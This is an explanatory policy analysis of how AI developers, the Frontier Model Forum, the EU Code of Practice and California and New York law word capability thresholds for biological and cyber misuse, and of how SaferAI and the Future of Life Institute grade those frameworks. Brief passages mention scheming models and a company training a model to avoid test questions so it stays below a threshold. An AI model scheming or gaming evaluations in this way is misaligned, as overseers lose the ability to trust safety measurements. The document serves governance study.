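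A number with an uncertain link to harm is more useful for deciding when to investigate a model than for deciding whether it is safe. Google DeepMind uses its alert thresholds this way, and developers could do the same with perplexity because they can measure it before they add reasoning and other skills. For example, they could agree that any base model scoring below 0.70 must undergo a new set of tests before anyone uses it. Someone would still have to decide which test results were dangerous, because that can't be determined from a perplexity score.

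## Attempts to agree on common threshold wording

OpenAI's perplexity proposal depends on developers adopting a new measure together. An earlier industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), compared the existing biological thresholds of the Forum's six member firms and concluded that they were typically "slight variations on the same core" threshold. A model reaches this shared threshold if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

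The Forum called this "non-expert uplift" and described it as an emerging consensus among AI companies and biosafety experts. It recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards, because information alone does not provide access to a laboratory or dangerous materials.

The Forum also gave a second explanation of the threshold, which does not quite match the first. In this version, a model crosses the threshold when its help "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled people need. A model that cut the time someone needed to produce an agent from a year to six months would fit this second version. But it is debatable whether the model "enabled" that person to produce the agent, because they could have done so without it.

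### The six wordings

The table shows the wordings in force in May 2025. The baselines for Meta and Microsoft come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report published in June 2025.

| Company | Degree term | Actor term | Baseline | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" | "Non-subject matter expert" | Other publicly available research or tools | "Reliably" |
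| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | "Significantly assist" | Basic STEM background, no specialised expertise at the start | Online resources of 2023 | None given |
| Google DeepMind | "Significantly assist", leading to a "substantial increase" in ability | "Low-resourced actor" | None given | None given |
| Meta | None in the threat scenarios; "significant uplift" (High) or "uniquely enable" (Critical) in the risk levels | Small cells of "low or moderate skill" | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | "Consistently", in one scenario |
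| Microsoft (High) | "Meaningful uplift" | "Medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | None given |
| OpenAI (High) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | None given |

The Forum's claim of agreement is strongest for the terms of degree, since "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are close to synonyms. Meta is an exception, because its term "uniquely" sets a much stricter condition. The Forum also reported full consensus on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. Google's wording does not support this, because "low-resourced" describes an actor's resources, not their skill.

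Amazon's threshold has the most conditions. The model must provide "expert-level, interactive instruction", the instruction must give material uplift, and a non-expert must then be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. OpenAI's threshold requires only that the novice can create the threat. Amazon's wording also describes a model that teaches people. An AI agent that chose the biological software, ran it and interpreted the results might let a non-expert succeed without instructing them, so Amazon would have to interpret "instruction" loosely to include such agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may soon coordinate much of this work.

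Microsoft has four levels, and the person receiving the help largely determines which one applies. METR quotes them in full:

- Low: the model does not respond to questions about such attacks, or gives only information that is already public.
- Medium: the model gives "some assistance" that increases a doctoral-level expert's ability to develop a known threat.
- High: the model gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing and delivering a novel threat, OR to a medium-skilled actor developing and delivering a known one.
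- Critical: an expert gets meaningful uplift towards a new threat that is "highly dangerous", OR making and delivering a known threat becomes "significantly" easier for people with little skill.

These levels leave a gap. Suppose a model gives a chemistry graduate troubleshooting advice that is not public but does not provide "meaningful" uplift. This is above Low because the advice is not public, and below High because the uplift is not meaningful. Medium doesn't fit either, because it covers only help to experts, who may already know everything the model told the graduate. In practice, Microsoft would probably choose Low or Medium.

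### One model under four thresholds

Differences in baseline can matter more than the undefined terms of degree. Suppose chemistry graduates with no experience in biology try to produce and disperse a harmless stand-in for a biological agent. They match the actors described in the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 25% of them succeed with a new model. Suppose also that the four companies have agreed to count an increase of 10 percentage points as "material", "significant" and "meaningful".

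| Company | Comparison group | Success without the model | Increase | Enough uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 | 5% | 20 points | Yes |
| Anthropic | Online resources of 2023 | 10% | 15 points | Yes |
| Amazon, if "tools" excludes other AI models | Today's research papers and search engines | 12% | 13 points | Yes |
| Amazon, if "tools" includes them | Today's tools, including other AI models | 22% | 3 points | No |
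| Microsoft | Today's tools, including open-weight models | 22% | 3 points | No |

The same model crosses OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds but not Microsoft's. Whether it crosses Amazon's is uncertain, because Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search, and because Amazon would have to decide whether people who succeed 25% of the time can "reliably" make a weapon. To reach the same verdict, the companies would therefore need a shared baseline as well as a shared definition of "significant". The dispute over Meta's "uniquely" showed that there are good arguments both for a baseline fixed to a particular year and for one that moves over time.

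The Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from "harmonized practices". It suggested that each company could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's, and share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. This might slow a race to weaker safeguards, but it would not help two companies classify the same model the same way.

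Anthropic, Google and Meta have all rewritten their thresholds since the brief but have not settled on a common baseline. Meta moved away from "uniquely", which brought its wording closer to the others' on how much help a model must give.

### The search for a definition of "significant"

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in its brief that "significant" is ambiguous. It wrote that developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable, and warned that this subjectivity may make it harder to set comparable safety benchmarks across companies. It suggested that a consensus on the meaning of "significant" might be useful, and listed the definition of "significantly enable" as a question for further research.

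In the meantime, the Forum listed five abilities that are strong signs of a crossing:

- generating or assessing ideas for biological threats through expert-level scientific reasoning
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping to design and formulate a weapon, for example by troubleshooting protocols
- helping to release or deploy it
- carrying out biological research autonomously

This detail helps evaluators decide what to test, but not which results count, since the model has to perform these tasks "significantly better" than the baseline resources. The Forum added that it was still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model had reached the threshold.

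Nine months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeated the admission about "significant" almost word for word. It describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds, one for models that significantly help people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that carry out whole attacks alone. Members again use different terms for the people being helped. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled" person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, while Microsoft's High level covers "low-to-medium skilled" actors.

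Cybersecurity thresholds also use terms that the biological thresholds did not. Several companies describe the target as "hardened", "patched" or protected by "state of the art" security, and the Forum found limited consensus on what counts as a security best practice. It also asked whether uplift should be measured per person or in total. If a model raised the success rate of 100,000 novice attackers from 0.1% to 0.2%, each novice would still nearly always fail, but there would be 100 more successful attacks. Another model might raise one expert team's chance of a major attack from 20% to 60%. Either change could be "significant", and a company that measures only the average person's improvement could overlook the additional attacks by novices.

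The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on agents cites the 2025 brief and still uses "significantly" and "meaningfully" without defining them. In September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no later brief on biological thresholds or on the meaning of "significant". The Forum had therefore published no definition in the 16 months after suggesting one. Its members may have discussed cut-offs privately, but outsiders cannot use a private understanding to compare companies. A common number would commit six competitors to adding safeguards at the same point, which is probably harder to agree on than a word each can interpret for itself.

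### A standard list of precursor capabilities

A few months before the Forum's brief, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposed replacing each company's capability levels with a standard taxonomy of "precursory capabilities". Matteo Pistillo, of Apollo Research, defines these as "but for" skills, meaning smaller abilities without which a model cannot have a more dangerous one. The taxonomy would arrange them in causal order, from basic abilities to those just short of enabling catastrophe.

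For a model that attacks computer networks by itself, for example, a simplified sequence might be:

1. Find a flaw in a program.
2. Turn the flaw into a working exploit.
3. Use the exploit to enter a network and move between its machines.
4. Do all this without setting off alarms.

A company could promise to add one safeguard when a model reaches the second step and stop development if it reaches the third. Evaluators could test each step separately, and outsiders could see which step triggered the company's response. Pistillo argues that this would give companies more warning and a clearer basis for agreement than a single vague threshold would.

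The Frontier Model Forum would first build a preliminary consensus among developers. Standards bodies would then turn it into a formal standard, working with experts from industry, government and universities. Pistillo prefers international bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to national ones such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because countries might otherwise adopt incompatible standards. Safety frameworks and laws could then refer to the finished list instead of defining their own terms.

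Pistillo discusses several objections. Researchers may not understand AI abilities well enough to break them down accurately, and new abilities may appear faster than anyone can update the list. Experts may also disagree about which abilities lead to catastrophe. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, and Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in slightly less time. Pistillo replies that experts could begin with the parts they agree on, and that the Forum or a small consortium could work faster than ISO. He cites a standard for rating servers' energy efficiency that an industry consortium developed and that later became part of an international standard.

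Pistillo also considers the objection that companies may find it easier to agree on what "meaningfully improved assistance" means than to build a new taxonomy. The Forum's members have had a common adjective since 2025 but have not published a definition of it, which weakens this objection. It also casts doubt on Pistillo's own plan, which relies on the Forum for the first agreement. The Forum's five indicators are a start, but it has not arranged them in causal order or shown that each is indispensable.

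The "but for" test also suits some threats better than others. Pistillo illustrates it with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A model acting alone must have every necessary skill itself, but a person using a model to make a weapon can get a missing skill from a colleague, a textbook or another model. A missing precursor is therefore weaker evidence of safety for uplift than for scheming. Meta's old requirement that all the enabling capabilities be present had the same weakness.

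Pistillo's plan for a standard list would also let each company set its own threshold by choosing which precursors pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. Companies would still need to agree on how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. Otherwise, a model that develops a working exploit in 5% of attempts might have reached the second step at one company but not at another.

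Standards bodies have begun to work on related questions. According to its publication list, the Frontier Model Forum commented in September 2025 on NIST's outline for a draft standard on testing and evaluating AI. AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from an Oxford research group and its partners, compared company frameworks with international risk management standards and looked for ways each could strengthen the other. Common testing methods would make companies' results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which result is "significant".

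### The EU Code of Practice

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries promised to develop shared thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice instead sets rules for the form of a threshold and lets each company decide its content. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to comply with their obligations under the EU AI Act.

METR quotes three conditions for a signatory's risk tiers. The company must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, although it may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached, so a company whose model had reached its highest tier would need to write another. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds would not meet the last condition for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already placed at the top level.

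Measurable tiers alone would not let the European AI Office, which oversees the Code, compare companies. If one company sets a tier at 30% of novices completing a set protocol and another sets it at 60%, both tiers are measurable, but a model that helps 45% of novices succeed reaches only the first. Pistillo quotes a request in an earlier draft of the Code that signatories define tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The three conditions in the final text do not include comparability.

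The Code's list of risks also uses terms of degree. It describes the weapons risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack. A company that copied this sentence into its framework would still have a threshold that depends on an undefined term, so the Code relies mostly on the word "measurable" to make thresholds precise.

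The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, adds three requirements that could make vague wording harder to maintain. A signatory must describe and justify its tiers. It must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. To forecast when a model will "significantly assist" someone, a company would need some idea of what counts as significant assistance. Finally, a company must record in a changelog how and why it updates its framework. A full changelog would show edits such as OpenAI's removal of the undergraduate biology course from its description of basic training.

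The chapter also includes a rule that, in cases of doubt, readers should interpret its list of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. This is better than no rule, but it applies to the Code's own text and not to the tiers that companies write.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It argues that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they must set the criteria in advance. That is true of a tier with a number, but if the tier contains an undefined "significantly", the company can decide what the word means after seeing the results, without changing the text. An undefined degree term therefore lets people postpone deciding how much risk they will accept. AIGI (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "sharpens the debate" because people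 have to make that decision.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm. As METR quotes it, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. These include giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

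New York's legislature used a similar structure in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or "materially enabled". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

These numbers are much lower than some others in use. The British figures below come from the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of major emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum, which cites the register, found no standard number among AI developers.

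| Text | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, "critical harm" | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

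An attack that killed 200 people could meet both states' definitions and still fall well below OpenAI's. California's law influenced the wording of at least one company, xAI, which used the law's figures for about six months.

The California definition sets a minimum size for the harm, but not for its probability or the model's share of the responsibility. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 60 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The attack is large enough to count, but the definition gives no cut-offs for deciding whether the added risk is "material" or whether the model "materially" contributes to the deaths.

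"Expert-level assistance" is also imprecise. It most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, but it does not specify the kind of expert, and a biology lecturer and a weapons scientist would give very different help. The phrase describes the quality of the help, whereas "significant uplift" describes the difference the help makes. A model could provide expert-level assistance but little uplift under Microsoft's baseline if several other chatbots already gave the same advice.

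The law leaves large developers to turn this definition into capability thresholds. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify models "that could pose a catastrophic risk", and may use several tiers. Each developer chooses which people to test, what to compare the model with, and how much help from the model is enough to meet a threshold. Two companies can therefore plan for the same catastrophe of 50 deaths, yet the same model can meet one company's threshold and not the other's.

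## How outside reviewers graded threshold wording

California and New York leave developers to write their own capability thresholds, and outside reviewers have graded the results. The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, several of which concern thresholds.

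### How SaferAI scored thresholds

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion. The researchers did not consider system cards or research papers, only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more of those documents.

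In the study's revised text, overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, three times the median. This is the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any framework.

The researchers treat capability thresholds as "key risk indicators", which are measurable signals of how much risk a model poses. Two criteria concern the wording:

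- Words: The company describes at least one threshold for each risk. The description should give a clear signal, follow from an analysis of how the harm could happen, and match the tests the company runs.
- Numbers: The company sets at least one numerical threshold for each risk. It gets some credit for choosing a measurable test without setting a limit.

| Company | Words | Numbers | Overall score |
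|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% | 24% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 25% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Meta and OpenAI both scored 50% for defining thresholds in words, and the researchers noted that each had several levels with different consequences. On the second criterion, which covers numbers, Meta scored 0%. Its levels depended on "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable", without numbers. OpenAI scored 25% because its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement specifies a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The researchers cited "meaningful uplift", with no explanation of "meaningful", as an example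 of the vague wording they marked down.

Google DeepMind updated its framework during the review, and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores for threshold wording and for defining acceptable risk. They cited edits including the removal of the figure and dates from the threshold for accelerating AI research. They do not mention in their summary of the changes that version 3.0 also added a baseline without generative AI, which made the misuse thresholds more precise in one respect.

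The researchers also marked Google down for setting mostly one critical level per risk. Extra levels can give earlier warning, but they don't make it clearer when a model has reached one. Microsoft has four levels and also scored 25%, so more levels were not enough for a higher score.

Ideally, a company would derive its thresholds from a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The researchers' example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies had published a tolerance that combined probability and severity. Google scored 10% for describing its tolerance in words, because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Without a tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is too high, however clearly the company has worded it.

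### What the overall scores hide

Threshold wording has little effect on a company's overall score. Risk analysis makes up 25% of the total, turning the risk tolerance into practical measures makes up 65% of risk analysis, and risk indicators make up 30% of that:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 ≈ 0.049, or about 5% of the total

The criteria for words and numbers each account for 45% of this, or about 2.2% of the total. Raising Meta's score for numbers from 0% to 100% would have added only about two points to its overall score. Anthropic leads mainly because of its governance and treatment of risks.

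Companies could improve their scores less by copying each other on thresholds than on governance. The best score for defining thresholds in words was 50%, and the best for defining them in numbers was 25%. A company that adopted the best existing practices would score 38% for its risk indicators, compared with 33% for Anthropic and OpenAI. It would score 75% for governance, where the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to adopt good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not have been invented yet.

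That explanation fits some threshold problems better than others. Choosing a defensible cut-off for "significant" uplift may require better science, but developers can state which year's tools form the baseline without it, as OpenAI and Anthropic had both done.

Some of the published subtotals also appear to be wrong. Meta scored 50% for words, 0% for numbers and 25% for monitoring changes in the outside world, a third criterion that carries the remaining 10% of the weight. The stated weights give a subtotal of 25%, but the table gives 33%. The difference changes Meta's overall score by less than half a point, but it makes the individual scores safer to compare than the subtotals.

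SaferAI's scores are also out of date for some companies. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and did not adjust the score when version 3.0 appeared. The policy has since reached version 3.4. The rewrite would probably have mixed effects on the wording scores, because Anthropic removed the 2023 baseline from its threshold for known weapons but added a numerical definition to its threshold for AI research. SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, are not directly comparable with its later ones because they covered all of a company's public documents.

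### The 2024 rubric and the Future of Life Institute's index

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a general method for grading frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published a framework. Graders give a framework a grade from A to F on each of seven criteria, which are divided into 21 indicators.

Credibility is the criterion most relevant to thresholds. It measures how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. Graders look for a plausible explanation of how the thresholds, tests and safeguards would prevent harm, then for evidence and expert agreement that support it. A precise threshold with no clear connection to harm would therefore score poorly on this criterion.

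The rubric's designers conceded that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. One of their remedies was a Delphi study, in which graders score a framework separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their scores. Stelling and colleagues drew on the rubric to describe what a framework should contain, but took their criteria from a 2025 paper that three of them co-wrote.

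The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also uses letter grades. Seven experts assessed nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. The grades also cover safeguards and governance, so they do not show what the experts thought of the thresholds alone. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Both companies were rated only one step below xAI, which still had numerical limits when the institute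 stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

### Who the graders were and whether they agree

One SaferAI researcher scored the thresholds, and two others checked the scores. The team published more than 100,000 words explaining its scores and suggesting improvements, so a company can see the reasoning behind a score it disputes. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall, but its scores for threshold wording were unremarkable, so there is no sign of favouritism on that point.

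The institute's panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. It also included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Encode's general counsel had criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The panel had relevant expertise, but not all its members were neutral about the companies.

The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed on Anthropic's B−. On the institute's scale, an A is worth 4 points, a B− 2.7 and a D 1. Four As and three Ds would average about 2.7 (19 ÷ 7), the same as seven grades of B−.

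The 2026 grades are a poor check on SaferAI's scores because Anthropic and Meta had rewritten their frameworks in the meantime. An earlier evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute is a better comparison because it describes the frameworks in force in autumn 2025, when SaferAI was grading them. Both groups found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mainly qualitative. The institute identified one numerical threshold for each company, in AI research.

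Outside reviewers disagreed about Meta's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had set no standards for how well its safeguards had to work at each level of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its security standards, citing the rule that only a small number of experts could access a Critical model. The rule limits who may have access but doesn't specify how well Meta must keep everyone else out, so it is debatable whether it counts as a standard.

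The two reviews are not independent either. The institute's sheet uses SaferAI's terms and some of its headings, and the index divides its assessment of frameworks into the same four areas. Their agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI shows that two groups can apply this scheme similarly, but doesn't show that the scheme measures the right things.

SaferAI's scale also relies on words of degree. A company gets 25% if it has "partially addressed" a criterion and 50% if it has "moderately addressed" it, and the researchers admit that the boundary is not always sharp. Moving one threshold criterion from 25% to 50% would raise the overall score by about half a point. Anthropic and OpenAI are only one point apart, as are Meta and Google DeepMind, so a few borderline judgements could reverse the order of either pair.

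### Whether a precise threshold earns points by itself

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed only the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could score well for thresholds set so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. The criteria offer some protection against rewarding irrelevant numbers, because a threshold is supposed to follow from an analysis of how harm could happen.

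xAI's scores suggest that this protection worked, at least in part. Its limits on restricted questions and dishonesty were among the clearest numbers in any framework, but it scored only 10% for numerical thresholds. Amazon scored 25%, although its biological threshold contains no number, possibly because it received credit for measurable tests. The Future of Life Institute likewise noted that xAI's limits were not tied to particular threat scenarios or safeguards.

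SaferAI may have given xAI too little credit for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse. The researchers gave xAI 0% on this criterion and wrote that no company had set such a target, for example a refusal rate above 99%. But xAI's limit on restricted questions was one, despite the test's weaknesses. The researchers may have counted the limit only as a measure of risk, in which case xAI's score depended partly on how they classified it.

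### The case for open wording

Developers have good reasons not to put a number in every threshold. The science is too immature for anyone to say with confidence how much more often novices would have to succeed in a laboratory before a catastrophe became significantly more likely. A company that wrote "15 percentage points" would be guessing, and readers might mistake the guess for a scientific finding. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung accept that scientific evidence about safety frameworks often does not exist yet.

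Fixed numerical thresholds also go out of date, because new models can quickly become too capable for the underlying tests to measure. If a company has to amend its policy each time this happens, it may spend months following a rule that its own staff know is useless.

A published number also gives a company a target to stay below. If 10% on a test triggers expensive safeguards, the company can train the model to avoid the test's questions until it scores 9%, without making it any safer. Even honest staff may begin to treat 9% as safe because the policy does not require them to act.

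The strongest argument for using judgement rather than a simple numerical rule is that dangerous ability may show up only when evaluators consider several kinds of evidence together. If Anthropic had relied only on the uplift ratio from its planning trial, it could have released Claude Opus 4 without stricter safeguards. Judgement led to more protection than a numerical rule might have required, as it did in OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent.

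Precise promises can also mislead people if a company will not keep them. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. A government that relies on an exact threshold may be less prepared than one that knows the company will use its judgement. Stelling and colleagues cite the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. This could happen if staff concentrated on meeting the rule instead of looking for the most serious danger.

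### Deciding in advance what evidence would count

SaferAI's criteria leave room for judgement. A threshold written in words can earn full marks on the first criterion if it gives a clear signal and matches the company's tests. Stelling and colleagues object to leaving the decision about what counts until the results are in. They want companies to make their response to crossing a threshold predictable and to decide beforehand what would prove their safeguards sufficient. They also accept outside audits in place of some public commitments, which would help when the details are too dangerous to publish.

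A hypothetical rule shows how a company could do this for a threshold about "significantly" helping novices. Before testing a model, the company publishes three kinds of evidence that would count:

- In an uplift trial, novices succeed at least 10 percentage points more often with the model than with the tools of 2023.
- The model beats the median specialist on at least three of four named tests.
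- At least four of seven outside experts conclude that the model would get a novice past a step that normally requires a specialist.

If the model meets any two conditions, the company treats the threshold as crossed. If it meets one, the company applies the safeguards while it investigates. The company can always add safeguards for other reasons, but to overrule a crossing, it must get an outside reviewer's agreement and publish its explanation.

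This rule addresses most of the arguments for open wording. It combines several kinds of evidence, so a model cannot avoid the safeguards by doing badly on one test. The company can keep the test questions private to make them harder to train for. It can replace outdated tests between models, as long as it records the change before it sees the next model's results. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 of its framework as proof that companies can revise a framework openly, even though that revision removed commitments to pause.

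The rule does not make the science more mature, and 10 percentage points is still a guess. But a company that writes only "significantly" will have to make a similar guess later, when it knows which answer would delay its product.

How much open wording matters depends on the framework's purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company learn how to manage risk and letting outsiders hold it to account. Open wording suits the first purpose, and they think current frameworks serve it better than the second. Mowshowitz similarly said that the flexibility of Anthropic's version 3.0 left trust as the "central principle". California's law relies more on accountability, because it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks.

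A rule decided in advance will also sometimes restrict a harmless model, because the company in the example can add safeguards freely but needs outside agreement to overrule a threshold crossing. A biology tutor that explains laboratory methods unusually well might meet two of the conditions without giving anyone a realistic route to a weapon, and students would have to wait for the outside reviewer to agree.
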